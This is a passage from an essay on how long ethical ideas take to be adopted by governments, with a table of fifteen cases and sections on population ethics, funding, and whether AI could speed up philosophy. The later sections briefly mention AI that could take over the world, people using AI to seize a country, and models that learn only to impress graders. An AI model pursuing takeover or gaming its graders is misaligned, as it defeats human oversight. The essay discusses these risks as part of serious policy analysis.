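A funder who believes the first hypothesis should pay for basic moral theory and start early. One who believes the second would do better to pay people to find promising ideas that already exist, turn them into workable rules, and get to know the officials who might use them. Under the third, the money should go to campaigns or to technology such as meat substitutes.

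The second hypothesis has the best support, though the evidence is thin and comes mostly from cases that philosophers chose to write about. Even if it is true, it wouldn't justify ending support for basic theory, because organisers need ideas to work with. The 0.05 percent figure shows that current spending is small, but not that more spending would speed things up, since one would also expect low spending if extra money did little good.

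Funders could improve the evidence. If they have more good proposals than money, they could choose by lottery among the most closely matched and then track whether officials or campaigners used the winners' work more than the losers'. They could also offer secure posts or anonymous publication to authors who might lose their jobs over their conclusions. Bentham had finished his essay by about 1785 but had no safe way to publish it.

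## What separates fast cases from slow ones?

Kansas adopted brain death two years after the Harvard report and Japan took 29, although hospitals in both places had ventilators. Comparing cases like these can rule out explanations that look convincing in a single history, though it can't prove what made the difference.

The table lists fifteen cases in order of lag, measured from the best-supported start date to official adoption.

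| Idea | Stated | Adopted | Lag in years | Triggering event | Who bore the cost | Who had to agree | Agreement on theory needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain death, Kansas | 1968 | 1970 | 2 | Ventilators and transplants | Families who objected | One state legislature | No |
| Welfare rules for factory farms, Britain | 1964 | 1968 | 4 | Harrison's book | Farmers, slightly | Parliament | No |
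| Recognition of octopuses and crabs as sentient, Britain | 2017 | 2022 | 5 | A bill already in Parliament | Hardly anyone | Parliament | No |
| Rules on loss of control of AI, EU | 2014 | 2024 | 10 | ChatGPT | A few AI companies | European Parliament and Council | No |
| Committee review of research, US | 1953 | 1966 | 13 | Cancer-cell injections in Brooklyn | Researchers | One agency | No |
| Value of a statistical life, US | 1968 | 1983 | 15 | Reagan's order | Employers | One agency and the White House | No |
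| Consent to research, US | 1947 | 1974 | 27 | Tuskegee | Researchers | One department, pressed by Congress | No |
| Rules against biased software, EU | 1996 | 2024 | 28 | Scandals from 2016 | Employers, banks, public offices | European Parliament and Council | No |
| QALYs, England | 1970 | 1999 | 29 | The "postcode lottery" | Drug companies, some patients | The government | No |
| Brain death, Japan | 1968 | 1997 | 29 | None (the Wada affair caused delay) | Families who objected | Parliament | No |
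| Ban on cruelty to horses and cattle, Britain | 1789 | 1822 | 33 | None obvious | Owners and drivers | Parliament | No |
| Ban on the slave trade, Britain | 1771 | 1807 | 36 | Loss of the American colonies | Planters and slave traders | Both houses of Parliament | No |
| Recognition of animal sentience, EU | 1789 | 1997 | 208 | A treaty under revision | Hardly anyone | All 15 governments | No |
| Equal weight for animal suffering | 1975 | Not yet | Over 51 | None | Farmers and meat eaters | Each country's legislature | Probably |
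| Expected utility as a general rule for US regulators | 1944 | Not yet | Over 82 | None | Unclear | The president or Congress | Probably |

Eleven of the fifteen cases took more than ten years or are still open, and the median lag is 28 years. The median stays the same if the lag for brain death is measured to when half the American states had a statute, which took eleven years, instead of to when Kansas had one.

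Two of the four fastest ideas were fast partly because they were narrow. Harrison and Birch each extended an existing legal concern for animal suffering to animals the law had neglected. The farm rules took four years if counted from Harrison, but 179 if counted from Bentham.

### Five explanations, each with a case that fits badly

New technology is the most obvious explanation, but it fits only some cases. Ventilators made it hard for American hospitals to avoid a decision about death, and ChatGPT made AI hard for governments to ignore. But Japan's 29-year wait doesn't fit, and committee review spread fairly quickly without new technology.

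Ideas that do little harm to powerful people's interests are not always adopted sooner. Octopuses and crabs were a quick case of this kind, but recognising sentience in an EU treaty harmed almost nobody and took 208 years, mostly because nobody asked for it. Banning the slave trade hurt some of the richest people in Britain and still took only 36 years from Benezet's book.

A mid-level principle helps people with different beliefs support the same rule, but it gives them no reason to act quickly. "Get the subject's consent" and "don't be cruel to animals" are among the most widely acceptable moral rules, yet they took 27 and 33 years.

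Some ideas came into use quickly because one body could adopt them alone. The US Public Health Service could require committee review in 1966 because it paid for the research. British ministers had similar power over the NHS, yet QALYs took 29 years to be adopted.

Brain death also fits this explanation badly because no single body could adopt it for the whole United States. Having many separate legislatures makes an early first adoption more likely. If each of fifty legislatures independently has a 5 percent chance of acting in any year, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one acts in the first year. A country with one such legislature would need about fourteen years to reach a 50 percent chance. Part of the gap between Kansas and Japan may come from comparing the fastest of fifty legislatures with Japan's only one.

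The last possible explanation for fast adoption is a formula that officials can calculate. Schelling's division gave regulators a number they could use immediately. But opponents can also use a formula to see exactly who loses, which made QALYs an easy target in the United States. Expected utility is also a formula, but regulators have never had a general duty to maximize it.

### Sunstein on agreement and Kingdon on timing

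None of the thirteen adopted ideas required people to agree on a theory, so this can't explain why some were adopted faster than others. It also raises the question of how people agreed at all.

As Toulmin described it, the National Commission's work on research ethics produced what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an *incompletely theorised agreement*. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes people in legal disputes who agree on a result and on a modest reason for it without settling fundamental principles. If they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. John Stuart Mill had earlier observed that people with different ultimate standards often agree on "secondary ends", in a passage that opens Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*.

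Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also describes a reverse kind of agreement, in which constitution writers agree on abstractions such as free speech or equality while disagreeing about much else. Most AI principles, with their general calls for fairness, are agreements of this kind. Such an agreement can look like fast uptake even though the hard decision has yet to be made.

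John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* tried to explain why governments take up proposals when they do, using 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy. Kingdon, a political scientist, thought that three things develop more or less separately: the problems officials worry about, the proposals specialists work on, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A *policy window* is a short period in which a problem or a political change gives a proposal a chance of being adopted. Someone still has to connect the proposal to that problem or change before attention moves on. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and found that they often had a proposal ready years before the problem it eventually solved.

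Peter Roberts fits this description because he had his wording on animal sentience ready nine years before a new EU treaty created an opportunity to get it adopted.

Kingdon's theory is hard to test in hindsight, because a historian can nearly always find a window if an idea succeeded and say there wasn't one if it failed. The theory is easier to test on windows whose dates are known in advance, such as elections and the expiry of laws.

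### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The limit on embryo research is a useful check on these explanations because they were not based on it. In many countries, scientists are not allowed to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978. The limit appeared the following year in the Ethics Advisory Board's report to the American health department, *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). The board held that an embryo deserves "profound respect" but not necessarily all the rights of a person, a middle position that the National Academies later quoted.

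Britain set up its own inquiry in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The Warnock Committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) declined to say when life or personhood begins, on the ground that such questions look factual but are partly moral. It asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. Witnesses had suggested several limits:

| Proposed limit | Reason |
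|---|---|
| About day 6 | The embryo begins to attach to the womb |
| Days 11 to 13 | It has finished attaching |
| Day 17 | The nervous system starts to develop |
| Days 22 to 23, less a margin for safety | The tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord begins to close, so pain might eventually be possible |

The committee chose 14 days because a structure called the primitive streak forms at about day 15. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) credits the idea to the biologist and committee member Anne McLaren. An embryo can't split into twins after the streak forms, so McLaren thought that if she had to say when she became herself, she would choose that point. The committee admitted that no stage of development was more important than the others, but it wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety.

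Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos. Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, called the choice of a 14-day limit "not utilitarian at all, but intuitive", and said she had hoped for a rule that everyone could consent to despite their reservations. Peter Singer and Deane Wells had proposed filling such committees with experts in ethics. Warnock replied that people who knew all the theories would still disagree, and that nobody would give up a belief about birth or death because an expert told them to.

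Critics on both sides complained that the limit was arbitrary and that the committee had dodged the main question. Cavaliere answers that the committee's job was to find a workable compromise and keep the public's trust, and that this didn't require the most consistent moral view.

Parliament put the 14-day limit into law in 1990, six years after the Warnock report and eleven years after the American report. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* reports that almost every country that expressly permits embryo research now has some version of the limit.

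All five explanations predict fairly quick adoption of the 14-day limit. IVF had produced spare embryos that somebody had to deal with, Parliament had the authority to act, and a limit in days is easy to check. The limit also barely restricted scientists. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, calls it "a truly academic issue" for most of its history, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for more than about seven days.

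The British case fits every explanation, so it can't show which is right. The American case is more helpful because the technology and the proposed limit were the same, but no federal law has ever made the limit binding. Federal rules required the board's approval before the government could fund IVF research, and the government let the board's charter run out in 1980. The National Academies later described the result as a policy that in effect prohibited federal funding for embryo research. This supports the explanation about a body with authority. But abortion politics could also explain the difference, since Warnock's terms of reference left abortion out and American politicians found it much harder to separate abortion from embryo research.

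In 2016 two research groups kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and calls to extend the 14-day limit soon followed. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* (Appleby and Bredenoord, 2018) argued for 28 days because an embryo of that age has no working neural connections and can't feel pain. The HFEA, Britain's regulator, has also recommended an extension. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, recommended a maximum of 30 days.

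The ethicist Anna Smajdor, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, doubts that the limit was ever a real moral constraint, since scientists accepted it until they could reach it, then objected. She also notes that the public's belief in the benefits of longer research comes from the scientists who want to do that research.

Ten years after the experiments, Parliament hasn't changed the law. It doesn't have to, even with the new technology, because scientists can stop at 14 days. By contrast, an American hospital that postponed a decision about brain death kept an intensive-care bed occupied. This suggests a narrower version of the first explanation, in which technology speeds up a decision only if doing nothing causes problems.

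### Population ethics

Population ethics asks how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave it its modern form in *Reasons and Persons*, published in 1984, the same year as the Warnock report.

Suppose we can score each person's welfare, with zero meaning a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it:

| | People | Welfare each | Total | Average |
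|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| World Z | 2,000 billion | 1 | 2,000 billion | 1 |

If the best world is the one with the highest total wellbeing, then Z, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living, is better than A, a smaller population whose lives are very good. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. Ranking worlds by average wellbeing avoids it but has a worse result. If everyone in a world is in agony at −100, adding people in slightly milder agony at −90 would count as an improvement.

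Rejecting both formulas doesn't solve the problem, because a series of small steps leads from A to Z:

1. Start with A and add some people whose lives are worth living but worse than those of the people already there. Nobody loses, so this doesn't seem to make things worse.
2. Make everyone equal, at a level slightly above the new average. This seems to make things better.
3. The result is a larger population in which each person is somewhat worse off than in A. Repeat until you reach Z.

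To avoid Z, you have to reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius later proved, for several short lists of conditions that most people find hard to deny, that no theory can meet every condition on the list. Twenty-nine philosophers and economists agreed in a 2021 joint statement that a theory shouldn't be rejected just because it implies the repugnant conclusion, but they left open which theory is right.

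No government has officially adopted a theory of population ethics, so the case is still open after 42 years. Legislators still act on questions it covers. The British law that set the 14-day limit also required fertility clinics to consider the welfare of any child who might be born from treatment. Parliament passed this clause even though Parfit's work makes it unclear how treatment could be bad for a child who would otherwise never exist and whose life is worth living.

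Four of the explanations correctly predict slow adoption. Nothing forces a decision about the ideal size of a population, no body is responsible for making one, policies to change population size could be very costly, and there is no widely accepted mid-level principle. The explanation about formulas wrongly predicts fast adoption, since adding up welfare is a very simple formula.

Philosophers' disagreement can't be the whole reason, because they disagreed about brain death too. But the main theories of death agreed on the case officials had to deal with, whereas the total and average views disagree about whether adding people is good, which policymakers would need to know to set population policy. Sunstein's kind of agreement is possible only where rival theories reach the same conclusion.

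### What fifteen cases can prove

Five explanations that each either apply or don't can combine in 32 ways, more than twice the number of cases. An explanation can also fit by luck. If it has nothing to do with speed and has a 50 percent chance of applying to any given case, it has a 1-in-16 chance of applying to all four of the fastest. With five such explanations, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (15/16)⁵, or about 28 percent.

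The cases aren't independent either. Two start with Bentham's footnote, two with the Harvard report, and two end with the same EU law. All have selection bias, because they are cases historians found worth recording. Anyone who fills in the table also knows how each case turned out, and may look harder for a triggering event behind the fast ones. The two test cases have the same weakness.

Japan's case is still enough to refute the claim that new technology always forces a quick decision. To go further, researchers would need to score current proposals before anyone knows the outcome. The proposal to extend the 14-day limit would be a good candidate. It sets a number that is easy to check and the regulator supports it, but there is no deadline, so quick adoption would count against the view that officials move fast only when they have to.

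### The 17-year figure in medicine

Medical researchers have studied delays of this kind for much longer, and they often say that new evidence takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers and found that few were comparable. Three studies had arrived at 17 years by measuring different things:

| Study | Start | End | Where the 17 comes from |
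|---|---|---|---|
| Balas and Boren, 2000 | Original research | Use in practice | Averages from separate studies, added together |
| Grant and colleagues, 2003 | The oldest of four generations of papers on newborn care, each citing the one before | The most recent paper | The result for three of five medical advances (the others took 13 and 21) |
| Wratschko, 2009 | Discovery of a drug | Sale | The top of a range from 10 to 17, with an average of 12 |

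Morris and colleagues calculate that correcting one of the figures in Balas and Boren's sum would raise the total to as much as 23 years.

The same paper also contains a less frequently quoted estimate. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, explain that Balas and Boren found that, across nine clinical areas, the use of a proven treatment or test rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a treatment or test takes 50 ÷ 3.2 = 15.6 years to reach half of its possible use. About 6.3 of those years pass before the finding reaches reviews and textbooks.

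More recent figures are similar. *So what?*, a review of research on putting evidence into practice, cites a study of five cancer-control measures that took 13 to 21 years, with an average of 15. Research Impact Canada's *17 years from research to impact* gives averages for health research in Hong Kong, from 11 years for Chinese medicine to 19 for dentistry. The Hong Kong figures come only from case studies of research that had an impact.

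The 28-year median for ethics ends with a law or an official decision, while the 15.6 years for medicine end with doctors changing what they do, so the two figures don't show that ethics is slower. Ethics rarely has data on when practice changes, which is the later stage. Official adoption in ethics is probably most comparable to a medical guideline. In British studies cited by Morris and colleagues, research took roughly 9 to 14 years to get from publication to a guideline for heart disease, and 6 to 11 for mental health. Medicine has standing committees to write guidelines, but most of the ideas in the table had no such committee.

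Thomson and colleagues also point out that nobody has established how fast uptake should be. Doctors widely gave heart-attack patients the drug lidocaine as a precaution for 25 years, without evidence that it worked.

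## Could more people and money produce usable results within a decade?

Extra researchers can shorten some parts of an uptake lag but not others. A larger team can dig out older arguments, work through objections and draft a rule more quickly. It can do little about the time critics need to notice flaws that appear only in use, the time officials and voters take to change their minds or retire, or the time a bill spends in a legislature. If we call the research and drafting *compressible* and the waiting *fixed*, then

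new lag = fixed part + compressible part ÷ speed-up

Suppose an idea would normally take 30 years to be accepted and used, and 12 of those years are spent on work that extra money could speed up. If the money makes that work go four times as fast, the 12 years shrink to 3 and the total falls to 18 + 3 = 21 years. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much of any real delay could have been shortened.

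| Illustrative case | Fixed part | Compressible part | Speed-up | New lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra effort | 18 | 12 | 1 | 30 |
| Faster research | 18 | 12 | 4 | 21 |
| Much faster research | 18 | 12 | 100 | 18.1 |
| Faster research and less waiting | 7 | 12 | 4 | 10 |

More research alone cannot shorten this lag to less than 18 years, because 18 years of it are spent waiting. Even if the research went four times as fast, the wait would also have to shrink by 11 years to bring the total down to ten.

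Making the work four times as fast would probably take far more than four times as many people, since newcomers need training and often duplicate each other's work. If each doubling of the staff made the work only 1.5 times as fast, the field would need almost eleven times as many people.

More research doesn't shorten the fixed part of the time, but other things can. The EU took 39 months to pass the AI Act but only about eight to amend it when a deadline was approaching. For consent to research, 25 of the 27 years passed before a reporter exposed the Tuskegee study. Although nobody can plan when a scandal will happen, funding journalists, or advisers who know the officials, might therefore save more time than funding philosophers.

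Older ideas need less additional time to be accepted and used, but only if people have already been criticising and spreading them. An idea that nobody read for twenty years may still need most of the time that a new one would.

### What commissions have done in one to four years

Small groups have several times given governments usable rules quickly. Roger Brambell's committee on farm animals reported within two years, Mary Warnock's committee on embryos took two years, and the National Commission took four to finish the *Belmont Report*. Jonathan Birch's team reviewed the evidence on crabs and octopuses in time for ministers to amend a bill already before Parliament.

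All of them started from existing ideas. Brambell could rely on an 1822 law against cruelty, and Warnock's witnesses brought their own proposed limits. Parliament acted on Brambell's report after three years and on Warnock's after six, so each committee's ideas became law within a decade of its appointment. It helped that the government had asked for the advice.

Failed commissions are easier to forget than successful ones. The Uniform Law Commission's committee on brain death worked for two or three years and stopped in 2023 without a new text. It had legal and medical expertise and a clear task, but its members couldn't find a rule that enough people would accept.

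The successful groups produced mid-level principles and left the foundational questions open. A mid-level principle is usable once officials can tell whether people are following it and supporters of rival theories can tolerate it. A foundational question, such as how to define death, is settled only when most specialists accept the same answer. A larger budget would have let the President's Commission survey more hospitals, but it probably would not have brought defenders of the whole-brain and higher-brain views closer to agreement.

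### Do extra philosophers produce more disagreement?

Academic philosophy has grown much larger and more specialised over the past half-century. Ross (2026), in *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, observes that philosophers now divide their labour much as scientists do, but are not converging on answers to the big questions. Someone who thinks that right actions are those with the best consequences has to ask which consequences matter, then what makes a life go well, then whether a pleasure counts if it is based on a deception. Each question has its own large literature.

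Scientists can divide a problem this way because they accept most of each other's results without checking them. Philosophers are reluctant to do that, with good reason on the big questions, where another expert would probably give a different answer. As a result, a larger field produces more arguments than anyone can check. Ross worries that most new papers only add to the disagreement.

His own conclusion is less gloomy, because he thinks philosophers can reasonably rely on each other when they share enough assumptions. Someone working on how to measure welfare can use a colleague's result without first refuting everyone who thinks lying is always wrong. Such a group might answer a big question correctly while the rest of the profession disagrees. But any particular philosopher is unlikely to belong to the group that is right, and a government official has no easy way to tell which group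 that is.

The fact that philosophy has grown without philosophers agreeing more doesn't prove that growth caused the disagreement. Questions that philosophers manage to answer sometimes leave the subject, as much of physics and psychology did, so the ones that remain may be the hardest. Still, a funder should expect more from twenty people with a shared brief than from twenty who are free to dispute it, because a commission's terms of reference supply the shared assumptions that Ross thinks a division of labour needs.

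### Philosophy with a deadline

Nick Bostrom went further in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, proposing that philosophers put off some of their oldest questions because more capable minds, either artificial or enhanced human ones, would later answer them better.

His argument depends on the idea that solving a problem usually makes the answer available earlier than it would otherwise have been, so the work is worth what it is worth to have the answer during those extra years. Suppose philosophers would settle a question in 2060 anyway, and more funding would bring that forward to 2050. The funding would be very useful if a government had to make an irreversible decision in 2055, but it would make no difference to a decision made in 2035.

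Bostrom therefore favoured problems that people need to solve before superintelligence arrives and that are *elastic*, meaning that extra effort makes a large difference. In the formula above, the lag for elastic problems is mostly compressible. He also wanted work that would be useful across many scenarios and moral views. He mainly recommended studying the strategic situation and building a community of researchers and donors who could act on what they learned. He thought encouraging kindness was also important, but that a few more people working on it would have little effect.

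In the online discussion *Superintelligence 29*, one reader objected that the hardest problems in Bostrom's book are philosophical, because they concern what is valuable. The reader would rather slow science down until philosophy catches up. The objection has some force, since people can't safely hand moral questions to a successor without first deciding what the successor should care about. Bostrom could reply that this makes the question urgent, so it passes his test. His argument supports postponing metaphysics more clearly than postponing ethics.

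*Which questions can’t we punt?*, a February 2026 post about research on AI strategy, applies a stricter version of the test. It recommends assuming that any question about the later stages of AI development can wait, unless we have a specific reason to think otherwise. The wait would end soon after the world's capacity for such research reaches 100 times what it is now, mostly through AI assistance. The post gives a rough estimate of five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Much work on AI welfare and on dividing up outer space fails this test.

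The post makes an exception for the question of how beings with vastly different mental capacities could live together. Answering it may take a lot of "serial time", meaning time for steps that must be done in sequence, however many people work on it. If so, most of the lag is fixed, and starting later would delay the answer by the same amount.

### Preparations that can't wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait, such as searching by hand for new drugs, because AI may soon be far better at finding them. But they think several kinds of decision will have to be made before superintelligent advice is available. For instance, someone might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and any better system built afterwards would then work for that person.

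Another reason to start early is that precedents can last for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to make major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last important treaty has stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

Some bargains are also easier to strike before anyone knows who will win. Suppose either the United States or China might end up controlling everything. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, so both have a reason to promise now that the winner will share. Once one country has won, it no longer has that reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that agreements of this kind would be very difficult to enforce.

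They also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, that would count as the start of an intelligence explosion. If governments had also agreed what to do at that point, this would shorten the fixed part of the lag, because they would not have to wait for a disaster to prompt them to act.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would start designing legal protections for digital minds now, while under the stricter test most such work would wait. Their case is strongest where legislators are already acting, as in Idaho and Utah, which have ruled out legal personhood for AI. It seems much more reasonable to delay writing a detailed constitution for a society of superintelligent beings, because nobody yet knows what those beings would be like. Bostrom himself told Raskin, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that there may be only a short time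 between when an issue emerges and when it is settled.

Slow projects may still be worth funding because it is so uncertain when transformative AI will arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts even odds on its arrival by 2038, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years. He defines it as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. On his forecast, a ten-year project that starts now has a slightly better than even chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. A 21-year project has a worse than even chance, but still a substantial one. Forecasters who expect AI to automate most office work within a few years would give both projects much lower odds.

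Ord's examples of slow work that succeeded include the founding of AI governance as an academic field. About ten years ago he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek them out. This is a good precedent for building expertise within a decade, though it doesn't show that the experts have settled any questions.

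### A long reflection

Another option is to postpone the deadline. Ord has proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire" (quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*). People would take irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems, only after that reflection. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson 2021) lists the lengths that supporters have suggested, from centuries to millions of years. These periods would be long enough for even the slowest ideas in the history of ethics to be accepted and used.

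According to *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, critics object that first removing nearly all risk of catastrophe would require irreversible decisions about world government and space, the same decisions the reflection was meant to inform. Hanson argues that many small local choices also add up to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a far more intrusive authority than preventing a nuclear war.

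MacAskill has since proposed more modest steps in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. The leading country could pause frontier AI development for one month, then decide whether it needs another. Or a month-long global convention could write a constitution that lasts only a year, after which everyone renegotiates. Governments are more likely to agree to a month than to a century, and they would know more when deciding on each extension than they do now. One commenter replied that people who oppose a long pause will also oppose a short one if its supporters openly hope to extend it.

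The benefit of a short delay also depends on how many answers people need. Suppose the chance of solving a single problem is 50 percent after ten years, 75 percent after twenty and 87.5 percent after thirty. The third decade then adds half as much as the second. If a good outcome requires solving four such problems, and their chances are independent, the chance of having solved them all is 6 percent after ten years, 32 percent after twenty and 59 percent after thirty, so the third decade adds slightly more than the second. Short delays therefore look best if one or two missing answers matter most.

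### When haste makes a mistake permanent

The drafters who wrote the Uniform Determination of Death Act in 1980 worked fast and overlooked the difference between "irreversible" and "permanent." Correcting the act has proved much harder than writing it, and most states still have it. Even so, a flawed act was probably better than leaving doctors without one.

Whether to hurry depends mostly on how long a mistake would last. Suppose legislators can adopt a rule now that has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, or wait nine years and cut the chance to 10 percent. Suppose also that a year under a wrong rule is as bad as a year with no rule.

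| How long a mistake would last | Expected bad years if they act now | Expected bad years if they wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 50 years | 15 | 14 |
| 100 years | 30 | 19 |

On these invented figures, waiting is better if a mistake would last more than 45 years. Oregon's formula for ranking treatments was a hurried mistake, but it did no harm because the state's commission dropped it before it took effect. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses forever could also lock in errors nobody can see yet.

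Expiry dates can help because they force legislators to review a rule, but they aren't a complete safeguard. MacAskill describes how a government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure its power for the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". One commenter pointed out that MacAskill's own temporary constitutions could become entrenched in the same way, first for a month, then for a year. A temporary rule is safer if the people who benefit from it don't control its renewal.

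### What looks feasible by 2036

The best prospects are questions on which officials can act without settling a theory and can later change their minds.

| Question | Usable answer within ten years? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| What precautions should companies take with AI systems that might be conscious? | Likely | Some steps are cheap and reversible, such as keeping old models |
| What should an AI system do if a president's order seems to break the constitution? | Likely | Developers have to choose some behaviour, and can revise it |
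| Which kind of fairness should a hiring or bail program meet? | Likely | The options are known, and a regulator could choose |
| Should anyone be allowed to send probes to settle other star systems yet? | Possible | People with different values could accept a temporary ban, but many governments would have to agree |
| Should AI systems be able to own property or sue? | Possible, for limited rights | One country could try it, but taking rights back might be hard |
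| Is a particular AI system conscious? | Unlikely | Theories of consciousness disagree, and AI systems learn from human writing to talk as if they were |
| How many digital minds should there be? | Unlikely | Theories of population ethics disagree about whether adding minds is good |
| Which decision theory is correct? | Unlikely | Specialists still disagree after 57 years |

"Likely" means a commission could probably draft a workable rule in time. Governments might still ignore it, especially where it would cost large companies money. The rule on presidential orders needs the least agreement because a single developer can adopt it, but that developer can also drop it on its own, as Google dropped its promise on weapons.

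For questions unlikely to produce usable results within a decade, extra money could still fund work on narrower rules. A regulator could require companies to report how many copies of a possibly conscious system they run, without deciding how many there should be. Developers could train each system to keep bargains with exact copies of itself. Evidential decision theorists would approve of this rule, and causal decision theorists could accept it wherever cheating would damage later cooperation. The two groups would still disagree about bargains that happen only once.

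## Could AI systems speed up philosophy and its uptake?

AI systems could do far more philosophical work than any funder could hire people to do. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, which Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing to provide "philosophy on demand". It develops arguments, looks for objections and puts together an overall answer. An AI company might use it to decide how much authority to give a research system that helped design its own tests. The prototype uses about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and Clay expects this to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027.

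Growth on that scale requires money more than people. Strohmaier (2026) predicts in *AI for Philosophy* that philosophy will become a capital-intensive subject in which AI systems drive a significant part of the research. But speeding up research this way shortens only the part of an uptake lag that people spend on research and drafting.

### The comparison with mathematics

Philosophers can work on Newcomb's problem without a laboratory or a clinical trial. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research group Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophy could therefore advance faster than the empirical sciences, where even a vast number of AI systems would have to wait for experiments to finish.

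Like philosophy, mathematics doesn't need experiments, and AI has recently sped it up greatly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and they contain hundreds of results on open problems. The average result took about three hours of computing, according to the company's figures in Weinberg (2026), *Those OpenAI Math Results*.

A mathematician who works in AI explained why philosophy may not follow mathematics, in a comment on Kaufman's *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, an August 2026 post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. Developers give a model a task, let it try several times, grade the attempts and reinforce the best one. In mathematics, a program can grade the attempts by translating them into the language of a proof checker such as Lean and verifying every step. People can then trust a proof they can barely read.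 The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz found OpenAI's results too badly written to read without AI help, but thought there was a lot to learn from them.

Pensatura uses Lean too, but a proof checker can only confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises. In Newcomb's problem, the expected-value argument for taking one box and the dominance argument for taking both would both pass. Philosophers disagree about which argument starts from the right premise, and no program can check that.

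Developers can use a second AI model as the grader instead. The mathematician's impression was that this helps only a little, because models judge informal writing about as well as they produce it.

### Grading one generation after another

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a way round this problem that relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to write. Plenty of people can tell that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to match him. The plan has three steps:

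1. Human philosophers grade AI models on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the conclusions.
2. Developers use the grades to train models that are somewhat better than most human philosophers.
3. Those models grade the next generation, which grades the one after that, for as long as each can recognise work better than its own.

The main objection is that better reasoning may not lead to the truth. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might argue equally well and never agree. Bentham's Bulldog replies that just as anyone who knows enough biology can see that evolution is true, anyone skilled enough at philosophy can presumably see that some moral theories are true. He adds that people already know some substantive philosophical truths, and that skill at building consistent arguments can't explain how they know them.

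The comparison with biology is weak, because biologists have fossils and DNA to settle their disputes. The plan also depends on AI graders recognising work better than their own, which current models can't do reliably if the mathematician is right. Small errors could also build up. If each generation kept 95 percent of the previous one's good judgement, only about 60 percent would be left after ten generations, and by then people might not follow the arguments well enough to notice.

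### Choosing methods that work elsewhere

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman is arguably the most promising:

1. Developers train several superintelligent systems to form beliefs in different ways. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general theories.
2. They test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physics and forecasting.
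3. They put philosophical questions to the systems whose methods did best.

A method that works in physics might fail in ethics, though. Physicists may mostly need simple theories that fit the data, while getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this could make the plan fail, but he doubts that any other method would do better. He expects superintelligent systems to lack common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture. He would also combine the views of several of the best systems, so that one system's oddities wouldn't determine the result.

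Another difficulty is that if two systems forecast equally well, but one accepts the repugnant conclusion and the other rejects it, the test gives no reason to prefer either. It could still be useful for eliminating methods that do badly everywhere.

Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60 percent chance that people could, in principle, build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, but he doesn't say when. He thinks AI would probably get closer to the right answers than people do, even if it never reached them.

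Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, is more worried. He argues that we understand too little about how philosophy makes progress to automate it. Mathematicians can say what a proof is, but philosophers can't explain as clearly what they are doing when they get something right. Bentham's Bulldog could answer that no theory of philosophy guided evolution, yet it produced people who can do philosophy. A system can therefore learn philosophy without anyone understanding how, but developers would still need a way to tell a model that had learned it from one that had only learned to impress philosophers.

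### How good are current models?

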